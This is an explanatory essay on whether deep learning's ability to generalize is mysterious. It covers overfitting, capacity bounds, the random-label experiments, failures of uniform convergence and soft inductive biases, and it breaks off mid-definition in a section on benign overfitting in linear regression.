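# Is deep learning mysterious in principle? Statistical explanations, the case for a new science, and trust in scientific use

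## What "mysterious" means in the dispute over deep learning

Deep learning is a family of methods in which a computer improves at a task by adjusting a very large set of numbers to fit examples. These programs translate languages, recognise images and write code. They also predict well under conditions where statistics textbooks warned of failure, and researchers have argued for about ten years over whether that makes them mysterious. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the best-known puzzles also appear in ordinary linear models and fit decades-old theory. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call present understanding "primitive" and expect the explanation to come from a new mathematical study of training. The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, partly because people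 in this dispute use "mysterious" in at least four different senses.

### Training, test data and overfitting

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns numbers, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". It computes its output in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then applies a fixed nonlinear step to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. A network with many layers is called "deep". The weights are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of them.

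Nobody sets these parameters by hand. Training starts from random values, and Simon and colleagues list four ingredients for it: an architecture (the arrangement of layers), a data set, an objective and a learning rule. The objective, or loss, is a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs miss the right answers. The usual learning rule is gradient descent. At each step the computer works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

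θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ is all the parameters together, L is the loss, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η is the step size. In practice each step uses only a small random batch of the examples, so the procedure is called "stochastic" gradient descent.

Users want a network that generalizes, meaning that it performs well on data that played no part in training. A low loss on the training examples is only a means to that. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, illustrates the difference with two students. Ellie prepares for an exam by memorising the answers to every past paper. Irene has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns. An examiner can't judge from Ellie's perfect marks on old questions how she will do on new ones. For the same reason, researchers keep part of their data out of training and judge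 the network on that test set. A model has overfitted if it has fitted accidents of its training data at the cost of accuracy on new data.

A small curve-fitting problem shows how this happens. Suppose that y equals x, and that slightly noisy measurements at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 give the values 0, 1.3, 1.7 and 3. A cubic curve has four coefficients, enough to pass through all four points, so its training error is zero. The best-fitting straight line misses the two middle points by about 0.27 each. Yet at x = 4, where the right answer is 4, the cubic gives 7 and the line gives 3.85. *Generalization*, a set of Boston University course notes, makes the same point with a ninth-degree polynomial that has zero training error but wiggles too much to be trusted on new points.

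The cubic is also unstable. Had the measurement at x = 2 come out at 2 instead of 1.7, the cubic's answer at x = 4 would have dropped from 7 to 5.2, while the line's would have moved only from 3.85 to 4. Statisticians call this sensitivity variance. The line has the opposite weakness: if the true relation were curved, the line would miss it however many measurements anyone took, and that systematic miss is bias. For squared error the two add up exactly:

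expected error on new data = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the truth and the model's average prediction over many possible training sets. Variance measures how far single predictions scatter around that average, and noise is the error that no model can remove. More flexible models tend to have less bias but more variance. Because of this bias-variance trade-off, test error should follow a U-shaped curve as a model grows, first falling and then rising. Wilson quotes a standard textbook by Hastie and colleagues, which says that a model with no errors on its training data has overfitted and will usually do badly on new data. Wilson considers "trade-off" a misnomer because some models, such as averages of several different predictors, can keep both bias and variance low.

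This lesson often fails for deep networks. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, says that on many image and text tasks every network under consideration can fit the training data perfectly, and practitioners can still cut the test error by adding layers or training for longer. But the chapter warns that training a network until it fits noisy labels exactly is typically a bad idea, and it recommends stopping early when the outcome is partly random, as in predicting which patients will die. Overfitting can still happen, and the puzzle is why zero training error so often does no harm in a model with far more parameters than examples.

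### Two things to explain

Someone who asks why deep learning works may be asking either of two questions. The first is why training a huge network by gradient descent on a finite set of examples so often produces a network that generalizes. The second is what calculation the weights of a particular trained network carry out when it labels a given photograph a dog.

Why training works and how a trained network does its task are separate questions, and answering one can leave the other unanswered. A theorem might guarantee that a certain network will mislabel fewer than a fifth of new photographs without showing whether the network relies on ears, fur or the grass in the background. Conversely, researchers might trace the whole algorithm inside a small network and still not know why training produced that algorithm and no other. Simon and colleagues make roughly this division. They compare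 the study of training to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the features and algorithms inside trained networks, to biology. They suggest that anyone who doubts the second question is hard should try to write a function that tells cats from dogs using only pixel values, a problem people invented deep learning to solve because they could not write such a function themselves.

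Simon and colleagues attribute both difficulties to complexity, because a great many quantities change together, each affecting the others, in response to data that nobody knows how to characterise simply. Missing information is not the cause. An experimenter can record every weight, gradient and intermediate value, and knows the update rule exactly, whereas researchers in most sciences have less complete information about what they study.

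### Four readings of the word

| Reading | What a person who holds it believes | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Deep learning does what accepted theory says cannot or should not happen | Accepted theory that allows the behaviour |
| Not-yet-explained | Nobody has a full explanation now, whatever concepts it will turn out to need | A full explanation |
| New-concepts | Existing statistical and engineering concepts cannot supply the explanation | A full explanation in existing concepts |
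| Beyond-comprehension | No explanation exists that a person could follow | An explanation that a person can follow |

A method can break a statistical rule of thumb without contradicting statistical theory. The nearest-neighbour method, one of the simplest in statistics, stores the training examples and gives each new case the label of the most similar one. Provided no two identical examples carry different labels, its training error is always zero, because every stored example is its own nearest neighbour. By the textbook rule of thumb, it should therefore do badly on new cases. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that under mild conditions it approaches the best possible predictor as data accumulate. This is a little generous, because it holds when the labels are free of noise; with noisy labels, the classical result is that the error settles at no more than twice the best achievable.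 The Contradiction reading fails here because ordinary theory accounts for the method's performance.

The Not-yet-explained reading can be true even if the Contradiction reading is false. Wilson denies that large networks violate any sound theory of generalization, yet calls the question of why larger networks seem to favour simpler solutions a "fascinating open question". The Contradiction reading can also be true for at least one theory while the New-concepts reading is false. A network may do well despite the textbook warning about zero training error and still behave as another, equally old theory would lead one to expect. This is close to Wilson's own view. The Beyond-comprehension reading might be true of one question and false of the other. A person could follow a short argument for why training yields good networks but be unable to follow the billions of multiplications inside any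 one of them.

Only the New-concepts reading of "mysterious" directly supports the conclusion that deep learning needs a new science. A contradiction shows that some accepted theory is wrong or has been applied too broadly, but another existing theory may resolve it. The current lack of an explanation is a reason to work on the problem, perhaps with existing tools. The Beyond-comprehension reading counts against a new science, since such a science would presumably consist of explanations that scientists can follow. An argument for a new science that starts from "nobody knows why this works" therefore needs a further premise, that existing concepts have been adequately tested and cannot explain it.

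Sejnowski (2020) clearly states the Contradiction reading in *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence*, writing that the field's results "should not be possible" according to sample-size statistics and optimization theory. Even the small networks that Sejnowski and Geoffrey Hinton were learning to train in the 1980s had orders of magnitude more parameters than traditional statistical models and only modest training sets, yet they generalized surprisingly well with only a mild penalty on large weights. Optimization theory also suggested that training should fail. A network's loss is nonconvex, meaning roughly that it forms a landscape with many separate valleys, so a procedure that only moves downhill should get stuck in a poor one, but gradient descent rarely did.

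Taken literally, "should not be possible" is too strong on both counts. The statistical theorems guarantee that, with enough examples, error on new data stays below a certain level whatever the data are like. With too few examples the guarantee no longer holds, but error on a particular kind of data may still be low. Results on the difficulty of nonconvex optimization likewise concern worst cases. Elsewhere in the article, Sejnowski refers to failures that "conventional intuition" predicted, which is easier to defend. The article also partly resolves the second paradox. In a space of very many dimensions, most points where the slope is zero are saddle points, from which some direction still leads down, and a network with more parameters than it needs has so many good solutions ("a haystack of needles") that finding one is easier.

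The remaining mystery seems to fit the Not-yet-explained reading, and Sejnowski's historical comparison suits that reading well. When Joseph Fourier introduced the series now named after him in 1807, he could not prove that they converged, and critics questioned whether they were legitimate functions. Engineers used them to solve the heat equation anyway. The proofs came later and opened up a new branch of mathematics. Sejnowski expects a mathematical theory of deep learning to follow too.

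### The quarrel over alchemy

A related argument, about how much the lack of theory matters, began in December 2017 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the field's main conference. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht had won its Test of Time award for an older paper on kernel methods, which predict from a measure of similarity between inputs. In the acceptance speech, as Synced (2017) reported, Rahimi said that machine learning had "become alchemy". His charge was that practitioners had accumulated tricks that worked but that nobody could explain. In Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a teacher of cryptography finds the comparison apt for the ciphers used before Claude Shannon gave the subject a mathematical basis, and adds that alchemists apparently made many significant practical discoveries.

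Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, objected in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*: "It's insulting, yes. But never mind that: It's wrong!" LeCun argued that the telescope came before optical theory, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the airplane before aerodynamics, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He also warned that researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. He compared keeping to methods with good theory to looking for lost car keys under the street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

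LeCun's historical list is selective. Radio did precede information theory, as he says, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations had implied radio waves before anyone built a transmitter. The list also doesn't help to choose between the readings of "mysterious". Thermodynamics eventually explained the steam engine, but it needed new concepts, such as entropy, to do so. LeCun's argument does support the view that people may reasonably use and improve a method they cannot yet explain.

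In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches are important, but saw the problem as more with teaching than with theory. Experts had built up intuitions that newcomers could not acquire, because the field discussed whole models and never small building blocks. He proposed "simple experiments, simple theorems" as the remedy. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017), writing for both prize-winners, explained that by rigor they had mainly meant better experiments, like the controlled ones physicists run, and that "because it worked" should be "a justification of last resort".

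In the addendum, Recht also argues that gradient descent has no special power to learn. He says practitioners adjust their architectures until gradient descent can train them, then find that other optimizers, including some that reduce training error faster, give worse results on test data. If he is right, the remarkable fit between networks and their training method is partly a selection effect, because the combinations that failed never became standard. It is hard to say how large this effect is, and selection alone would not explain why so many combinations succeed or why the successful ones generalize.

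Both men assumed the Not-yet-explained reading. They disagreed about how urgent it was to find an explanation and what tone to take about the lack of one. Neither claimed that deep learning contradicts statistics or is beyond human understanding.

### Where the explanation might lie

The gap had still not closed by the spring of 2026. That April, Imbue, the AI company where Simon works, announced the Simon and Kunin paper in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), which opens by observing that deep learning works extraordinarily well and that "We still largely don't know why". The paper, by fourteen researchers, repeats Rahimi's charge almost word for word, saying that the training and use of large models remains "more alchemy than science". Like LeCun, it cites the steam engine and the airplane as precedents for theory arriving after the technology. It proposes a discipline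 called learning mechanics, which would predict how training unfolds the way physics predicts motion. Because these predictions would be about averages and other coarse quantities, a reviewer on the Alignment Forum, in *Quick paper review*, sees it more as a theory of important aspects of deep learning than of deep learning as a whole.

Wilson's position paper, which appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, disputes a narrower claim, the widespread belief that certain behaviours of large networks force a change in the theory of generalization. Wilson concludes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". This rejects the Contradiction reading and, for these behaviours, the New-concepts reading. It leaves open the Not-yet-explained reading for other aspects of deep learning. Wilson says the paper does not argue that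 deep learning is fully understood, and names several features that do set it apart, chiefly the way networks learn their own representations of data.

Both sides expect an explanation that people can follow, but they look for it in different places. Wilson would examine the solutions that networks reach and ask how simple they are, and regards the optimizer's particular path as helpful but not essential to good generalization. Simon and colleagues cite Wilson's answer, a built-in preference for simple functions, and agree that it captures an important principle. They then ask how a network of a given design, trained by gradient descent on natural data, comes to have such a preference, and they see no way to find out except by studying the training process.

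## Model capacity and the argument that learning theory failed

Wilson disputes the belief that large networks force a change in the theory of generalization, a belief that owes much to a set of experiments on capacity. A model's hypothesis space is the set of all functions it could represent with some setting of its parameters. Its capacity is how many different labelings of a data set those functions can fit, including random ones. For decades, limited capacity was a standard reason for trusting a trained model. If a model that could fit only a few labelings fitted the real one, it had probably picked up a pattern. A perfect fit is no evidence of a pattern if the model could have fitted any labels.

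### How capacity enters a guarantee

Suppose someone fixes a function before looking at any data. Its error rate on n random examples will be close to its error rate on future examples, for the same reason that a poll of a thousand voters comes close to the views of the whole country, and the typical gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Training spoils this argument, because it chooses the function after seeing the examples and picks one that does well on them. Statisticians repair the argument by bounding the gap for every function in the hypothesis space at once, so that the guarantee covers whichever function training picks. They call this uniform convergence. A uniform convergence bound is the smallest number ε for which, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

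|error on new data − training error| ≤ ε for every function in the hypothesis space

The price of covering every function depends on how many there are. For a space of N functions, a standard result gives, again with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

With 1,000 functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.022, so a function with no training errors should be wrong on at most 2.2% of new cases. If the space instead holds 2^10,000 functions, one for each way of labelling the 10,000 examples with two possible labels, the added term rises to 0.59. The bound is then vacuous, because tossing a coin would give an error rate of 0.5.

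Most hypothesis spaces contain infinitely many functions, so theorists need a measure of size other than the number of functions. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that the functions can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3, because they can label the corners of a triangle in all eight possible ways but cannot label any set of four points in all sixteen. The bound on the gap grows roughly as the square root of the VC dimension divided by n, so it is useful only when examples far outnumber the VC dimension.

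Rademacher complexity measures much the same ability on the actual inputs x₁ to xₙ. Toss a fair coin for each input to get a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the function h in the space H that agrees best with those labels, and average over all possible tosses:

R(H) = average over σ of [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

If every h(x) is +1 or −1, a space with a single function has complexity 0, because its agreements and disagreements with the tosses cancel on average, while a space that can match every pattern of tosses has complexity 1. The bound on the error rate is the training error plus R(H), plus a small allowance for an unlucky sample. For a space that can match every pattern, the bound is therefore at least 100% and places no limit on the error rate.

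### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran a test much like this coin-tossing one on standard networks. They gave a random label to each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained four networks on them with the same settings they used for the true labels. Two were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which slide small filters across an image. In the other two, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

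| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

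The surprise was the networks' accuracy on the training images. On new images, no network trained on random labels could do better than guessing, which gives 10% with ten classes. The networks also fitted the training data when Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of all images in the same way, shuffled them differently for each image, or replaced the images with random noise. The networks fitted noise images even faster than real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than two photographs of dogs do.

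On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, the full-size Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without being tuned for the purpose. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about what guessing gives.

Random labels lengthened training only by what the paper calls a small constant factor. Lawrence Chan's 2026 retrospective, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, puts the factor at between 1.5 and 3.5. When a reader asked what the experiments would have shown if theories like VC dimension had been right, Chan answered that the networks would have failed to fit random labels on data sets of the size they can generalize from, or would have needed far more training, say a hundred times as many steps. In either case the networks would have been unable, or nearly unable, to memorize, and limited capacity could have explained why they generalize. The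 experiment was therefore a fair test of the capacity explanation, which failed.

Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, right or wrong, and their test error rose steadily with the share of wrong ones until it reached 90%. They were evidently using whatever pattern was left while memorising the exceptions. (Wilson has since reproduced this result with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that is not a neural network.)

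The paper by Zhang and colleagues concludes that explicit regularization is neither necessary for good generalization nor enough to secure it. Regularization means any device that discourages complicated functions, such as a penalty on large weights (weight decay) or randomly switching off units during training (dropout). Practitioners rarely train without it, so defenders of capacity could reply that it might shrink the space of functions that training can reach. When Zhang and colleagues switched all of it off, test accuracy on ImageNet with true labels fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, which is a big loss in practice but still about 600 times the accuracy of guessing. With dropout and weight decay on, the network still fit 91.18% of the random labels. AlexNet was an exception, because with weight decay it failed to fit the random labels at all.

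A theorem in the same paper shows that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can memorise any labels for n examples of d numbers each. The construction places the examples at different points along a line and gives each one its own unit, which switches on just before that example. Working along the line, one can then set each unit's output weight to remove the error left at its example. For CIFAR-10, whose images Zhang and colleagues cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

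These results show why a capacity bound has to be vacuous here. Such a bound holds for any labels, including random ones. When trained on random labels, the networks made almost no training errors but misclassified 90% of new images, so the bound can't guarantee a gap between training and test error much below 90 percentage points, even for the true labels. The theorems are consistent with the networks' success on true labels but don't explain it. Like the nearest-neighbour method, the experiments contradict a rule of thumb but no theorem.

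Five years later, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) turned the experiment into a general test for any quantity proposed to explain generalization. The test computes the quantity once for training on natural data and once for training on the randomized copy. If the two values are the same, the quantity cannot be a good measure of generalization, because it does not distinguish a case where learning is possible from one where it is impossible. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity both fail. Uniform stability, which measures how much replacing a single example can change the result of training, also fails because it is a worst-case property of the training algorithm and does not depend on the labels.

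Low training error also fails to explain good test performance. *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* (Bansal, Kaplun and Barak, 2020) states that training performance may reveal "nothing at all" about test performance. *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, a commentary on the restatement, notes that a test-set score predicts performance on further data from the same source, within calculable error bars. But the test does not explain why the score is high.

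### Bounds that grow with more data

A quantity computed from the trained network can differ between true and random labels, because training on them produces different weights. Theorists have proved bounds on generalization error that depend on the size of the weights, on how far training has moved them from their random starting values, or on how much each layer can stretch its input.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how such bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until the right digit scored at least 10 higher than any other on 99% of the training images. With m training images, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), while the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the actual error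 to about 37% of its previous value but made the guaranteed limit almost five times as high. These bounds divide by √m, but the weight measures in the numerator grew faster. The product of the layers' stretching factors grew about in proportion to m, and the weights' distance from their starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4.

The old bounds based on counting parameters are enormous, but they at least shrink as data accumulate. How the newer bounds behave also depends on the training method. Nagarajan and Kolter updated the weights after every image, and they report that the bounds behave better when each update uses a larger batch. Still, a bound that rises while the error falls can hardly explain why the error falls.

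They suspected that the problem was uniform convergence itself, not the choice of weight measure. To show this, they constructed an example with a linear classifier, simple enough to work out by hand.

Every input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is a fixed vector s of squared length 0.005, multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. The noise is a million independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one millionth, so its squared length is very close to 1. There are 100 training points. One step of gradient descent, starting from zero, gives weights equal to the sum of all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The classifier scores a point by multiplying each of its numbers by the corresponding weight and adding the results, and it answers +1 if the score is positive. Points whose true label is +1 get the following scores.

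| Point | From the signal | From the noise | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New point | 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 | about 0 | about +0.5 | right |
| Training point | 0.5 | about +1 | about +1.5 | right |
| Training point with its noise reversed | 0.5 | about −1 | about −0.5 | wrong |

The noise in a new point is independent of the noise stored in the weights. In a million dimensions two such vectors are almost perpendicular, so the new point's noise contributes zero, give or take 0.01. A training point's noise is itself stored in the weights, so it contributes its squared length, which is 1. Reversing the noise makes that contribution −1, which counts against the right answer. Points labelled −1 behave the same way with all signs flipped. In the paper's own version the signal contributes 4 and the noise 32, so the reversed noise outweighs the signal by even more.

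The classifier is almost never wrong on new data but is wrong on all 100 reversed points. This matters because the noise is symmetric around zero, so the reversed data set is as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound may ignore a fraction δ of all possible training sets, but it must hold for every classifier on all the rest. With δ = 0.05, for at least 90% of the possible training sets, the bound must cover both the set and its reversed version. For almost any such pair, the classifier trained on one set has an error near zero on new data and an error of 100% on the other set. ε must be at least as large as the gap between these errors, which is nearly 1.

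A better description of the hypothesis space does not restore the old guarantee. The argument considers only classifiers that training produces, and it still holds when restricted to those with tiny test error. It therefore goes well beyond the random-label experiments, which left open the possibility that a small enough set of reachable functions would restore the guarantee.

Nagarajan and Kolter then looked for the same effect in a neural network. They drew points in 1,000 dimensions from two spheres with a common centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1, and trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to tell the spheres apart. As the training set size m grew from about 4,000 to about 65,000, the test error fell roughly as 1/√m. Next they moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of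 these points at every training set size. Plots showed that the decision boundary bulged around each training point far enough to take in the nearby patch of the other sphere, but ran between the spheres elsewhere. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general generalize because they are simple on a large scale, and that uniform convergence fails because they are complicated on a very small scale.

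The proofs cover particular constructions, and it remains a conjecture that the result holds for deep networks in general. Nagarajan and Kolter add that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularization. One of the paper's reviewers objected that other algorithms might generalize just as well in cases where uniform convergence does hold (NeurIPS, 2019). In the linear example, uniform convergence cannot explain why the classifier generalizes, but the arithmetic in the table explains it completely, using only elementary probability. So the failure of this one technique does not mean that an explanation needs unfamiliar ideas.

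### From a failed measure to a new theory

Readers of these papers often concluded that a new theory was needed because capacity had failed to explain generalization. This inference has three premises.

1. Capacity cannot explain why large networks generalize.
2. Capacity is all that accepted theory has to offer as an explanation of generalization.
3. If accepted theory cannot explain why large networks generalize, a new theory is needed.

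Together they entail that understanding deep learning requires a new theory of generalization.

The first premise is well supported, and some people thought it was already known. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces the gap between theory and practice to work by Peter Bartlett in 1996 and credits Zhang and colleagues with sharpening it. Lecture slides by Hartford on the 2016 paper, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, quote two opposing verdicts. The ICLR conference gave the paper a best-paper award, and its official summary of the reviews called it "groundbreaking". Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine-learning researcher, called the results "completely unsurprising" and added: "I'm surprised that the authors were surprised." Dietterich had a point about memorisation itself, since mathematicians had known since the late 1980s that a big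 enough network can approximate practically any function. It was much less obvious beforehand that gradient descent would find the memorising solution so easily at ordinary settings.

The second premise is the weak one, because bounds that do not depend on capacity were in textbooks before 2016. A reader of Chan's post pointed to a standard 2014 textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, which covers "nonuniform" learning. In this approach, the theorist divides a huge hypothesis space into a list of smaller classes and gives each a weight in advance. The bound for a function then depends on the size and weight of its own class, so adding very complicated classes further down the list does not weaken the guarantee for a function near the top. The same textbook covers PAC-Bayes bounds, which likewise depend on how strongly the chosen functions were favoured before anyone saw the data. Wilson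 dates PAC-Bayes to 1999 and a simpler relative to 1984, and bases much of the case against "rethinking" on them. Another of Chan's readers had long considered statistical learning theory useless in practice, having learned from the physicist E. T. Jaynes that Bayesian methods let models with too many parameters generalize well.

The history of the nearest-neighbour method is also evidence against the premise. The method has infinite VC dimension because it can reproduce any labels on any number of distinct points. Nagarajan and Kolter mention that theorists therefore regarded uniform convergence as the wrong tool for it and developed bounds based on stability instead.

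This objection defeats the inference but leaves much unexplained. A nonuniform bound is only as good as its weighting, and in 2016 nobody could say which weighting would favour the functions that networks learn from photographs. The reader who raised the objection conceded this, suggesting that a theorist at the time would have looked for "the right measure of complexity". Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds of the usual kind also become nearly vacuous in their constructions, so using a PAC-Bayes bound does not guarantee success.

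Chan's position comes closest to the third premise. Chan concedes that the post's title exaggerates, but does not expect classical learning theory to work and thinks that any theory aiming to explain large parts of deep learning should offer a clear new insight, as relativity and quantum mechanics did. Chan draws a comparison with Lord Kelvin, who used the physics of his day to calculate that the sun and the earth were some 20 million years old, when evidence from biology pointed to at least hundreds of millions. Further work with the same physics could not have corrected the error. The comparison illustrates the New-concepts reading well, but it assumes what it needs to show. Kelvin lacked a fact about the world, the sun's source of energy, whereas researchers know the rule by which a network learns and can record every step. They may still lack a concept, but the failure of capacity bounds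 is weak evidence of that while other bounds remain to be tried.

Another reader replied to Chan that theorists already regard VC dimension as largely defunct, and that newer theories of very wide networks use different notions of generalization. After reading more, Chan reported being slightly more positive about the field.

Zhang and colleagues claimed less than their title suggests. They concluded in 2016 that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which such large models count as simple, which is the Not-yet-explained reading. They also found the same difficulty outside deep learning. A kernel method, which is linear in its adjustable coefficients, fitted every training label in MNIST exactly and misread only 1.2% of new digits, without regularization. It had picked the exact fit with the smallest weights, but the size of the weights doesn't seem to explain its accuracy. When Zhang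 and colleagues first passed the images through a standard filter, the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390 and the error fell by half.

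## Preference for simple solutions in ordinary linear models

Zhang and colleagues tested a kernel method that could have fitted their handwritten digits in infinitely many ways, and it returned the exact fit with the smallest weights. Wilson bases a general explanation on this kind of preference. A model can be flexible enough to represent almost any function and still favour some of the functions that fit the data over others. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias. An inductive bias is anything that inclines a learner towards certain functions before training, and a soft one rules no function out.

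The older remedy for overfitting is a hard restriction, which removes functions from the hypothesis space. For example, a designer can turn a plain network into one that slides small filters across an image by deleting most of the connections and forcing the rest to share weights, so that the network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. A softer version would keep every connection and penalize departures from this structure. Wilson reports that for molecules, whose properties do not change under rotation, a soft preference for rotational symmetry often worked as well as building the symmetry in. When the data had only an approximate symmetry, the soft version did much better.

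### Choosing among exact fits

A cubic w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + w₃x³ passes through the points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) exactly when w₀ and w₂ are zero and w₁ + w₃ = 1. The functions x, x³ and 5x − 4x³ all meet this condition, but at x = 2 they give 2, 8 and −22. They fit the data equally well, so any prediction at x = 2 depends on a preference for some solutions over others.

Suppose the preference is for small coefficients, all penalised equally. Splitting the total evenly minimises w₁² + w₃², which gives 0.5x + 0.5x³ and predicts 5 at x = 2. If the squared coefficient of xʲ is instead weighted by 10ʲ, the penalty becomes 10w₁² + 1,000w₃². The solution is then about 0.99x + 0.01x³, which predicts 2.06 at x = 2. Both solutions fit the data perfectly and have the same number of parameters.

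The two predictions differ far more in larger models. With a polynomial of order 150, the model with the weighted penalty still predicts 2.06, while the model with the equal penalty spreads the total over 75 odd powers and predicts a 44-digit number.

With the weighted penalty, the cubic can still fit other data. If the three labels are 2, −1 and 0, the fitted cubic is about −1 − 0.99x + 2x² − 0.01x³, which passes through all three points. A hard restriction to straight lines would have suited the first data set, but no straight line passes through these points. The least-squares line misses them by about 0.67, 1.33 and 0.67.

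Wilson's main example is a 150th-order polynomial trained with the same kind of penalty:

loss = (1/2σ²) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1

The first sum measures the misfit, which a small σ penalises heavily. The second sum penalises higher powers progressively more, so the polynomial uses them only when the lower ones cannot fit the data. Wilson shows that this polynomial fits both simple and complicated curves reasonably well, and fits pure noise perfectly. Wilson also compares a second-order polynomial, an ordinary 15th-order one and a 15th-order one with the rising penalty on three problems, averaging over 100 fits. The penalised polynomial matches or outperforms the other two on every problem and at every training set size.

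Wilson also uses the polynomial to correct a standard textbook, Christopher Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006). Bishop compared polynomials by how probable each made the training data, and found that one of intermediate order scored highest. Wilson attributes this result to Bishop's equal penalty on all the coefficients, which makes high-order polynomials vary wildly before they are fitted to any data. With a penalty that rises with the order, the same comparison can favour a polynomial of any order.

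### Fitting noisy labels

A Gaussian process extends this idea to infinitely many parameters. It is a probability distribution over functions, which the user specifies by choosing a kernel. The kernel sets how strongly the function's values at any two inputs are correlated. With the common RBF kernel, the correlation fades smoothly with distance, so smooth functions have higher prior probability, but the model can still fit any labels on distinct inputs.

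Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, used such a model to repeat the experiment in which networks fitted a mixture of right and wrong labels on CIFAR-10. They trained ten Gaussian processes, each to separate one class from the other nine, and gave every image the class whose model was most confident. The combined model fitted all the training labels, including the altered ones, and still classified new images reasonably well, though its accuracy fell steadily as the share of altered labels rose. They also computed the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model assigned to the training labels before training. It fell as more labels were altered, both for the Gaussian process and for a neural network, so it distinguishes natural from randomised data, unlike VC dimension and Rademacher complexity.

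An even simpler model shows part of the pattern. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on handwritten digits. With weak regularization, it generalized well when trained on the true labels and perfectly memorized random ones.

These results show that networks are not the only models that can memorise noise and yet generalise from real data. But "benign overfitting" has two senses. Wilson uses the broader one, in which a model can fit noise and also does well on structured data. In the stricter sense, the model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible.

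A preference for low powers is not enough to guarantee the stricter kind, in which fitting noise is harmless, and a further condition is needed. In the cubic example, suppose a measurement error makes the label at x = 0 come out as 0.3. The weighted penalty still gives an exact fit, but the fit now includes a −0.3x² term, and the prediction at x = 2 drops by 0.9, from 2.06 to 1.16. The same error would move the best straight line's prediction by only 0.1. The Gaussian process and the networks also did worse with each increase in wrong labels.

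### When an exact fit to noise does no harm

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, found that condition for linear regression. Let X be a table with n rows, one for each training example, and d columns, one for each feature. If d is greater than n, infinitely many weight vectors w satisfy Xw = y exactly. Bartlett and colleagues study the one with the smallest sum of squares:

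ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

(The formula in Wilson's paper, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, works only when d is no greater than n, because otherwise the inverse does not exist.) Gradient descent started from zero reaches this minimum-norm solution without any penalty in the loss. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights stay in the span of those inputs, and only one exact fit lies in that span.

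The condition concerns how much the inputs vary in different directions. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the principal directions of the inputs, which are the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. Bartlett and colleagues define two measures of how many directions remain after the k largest:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

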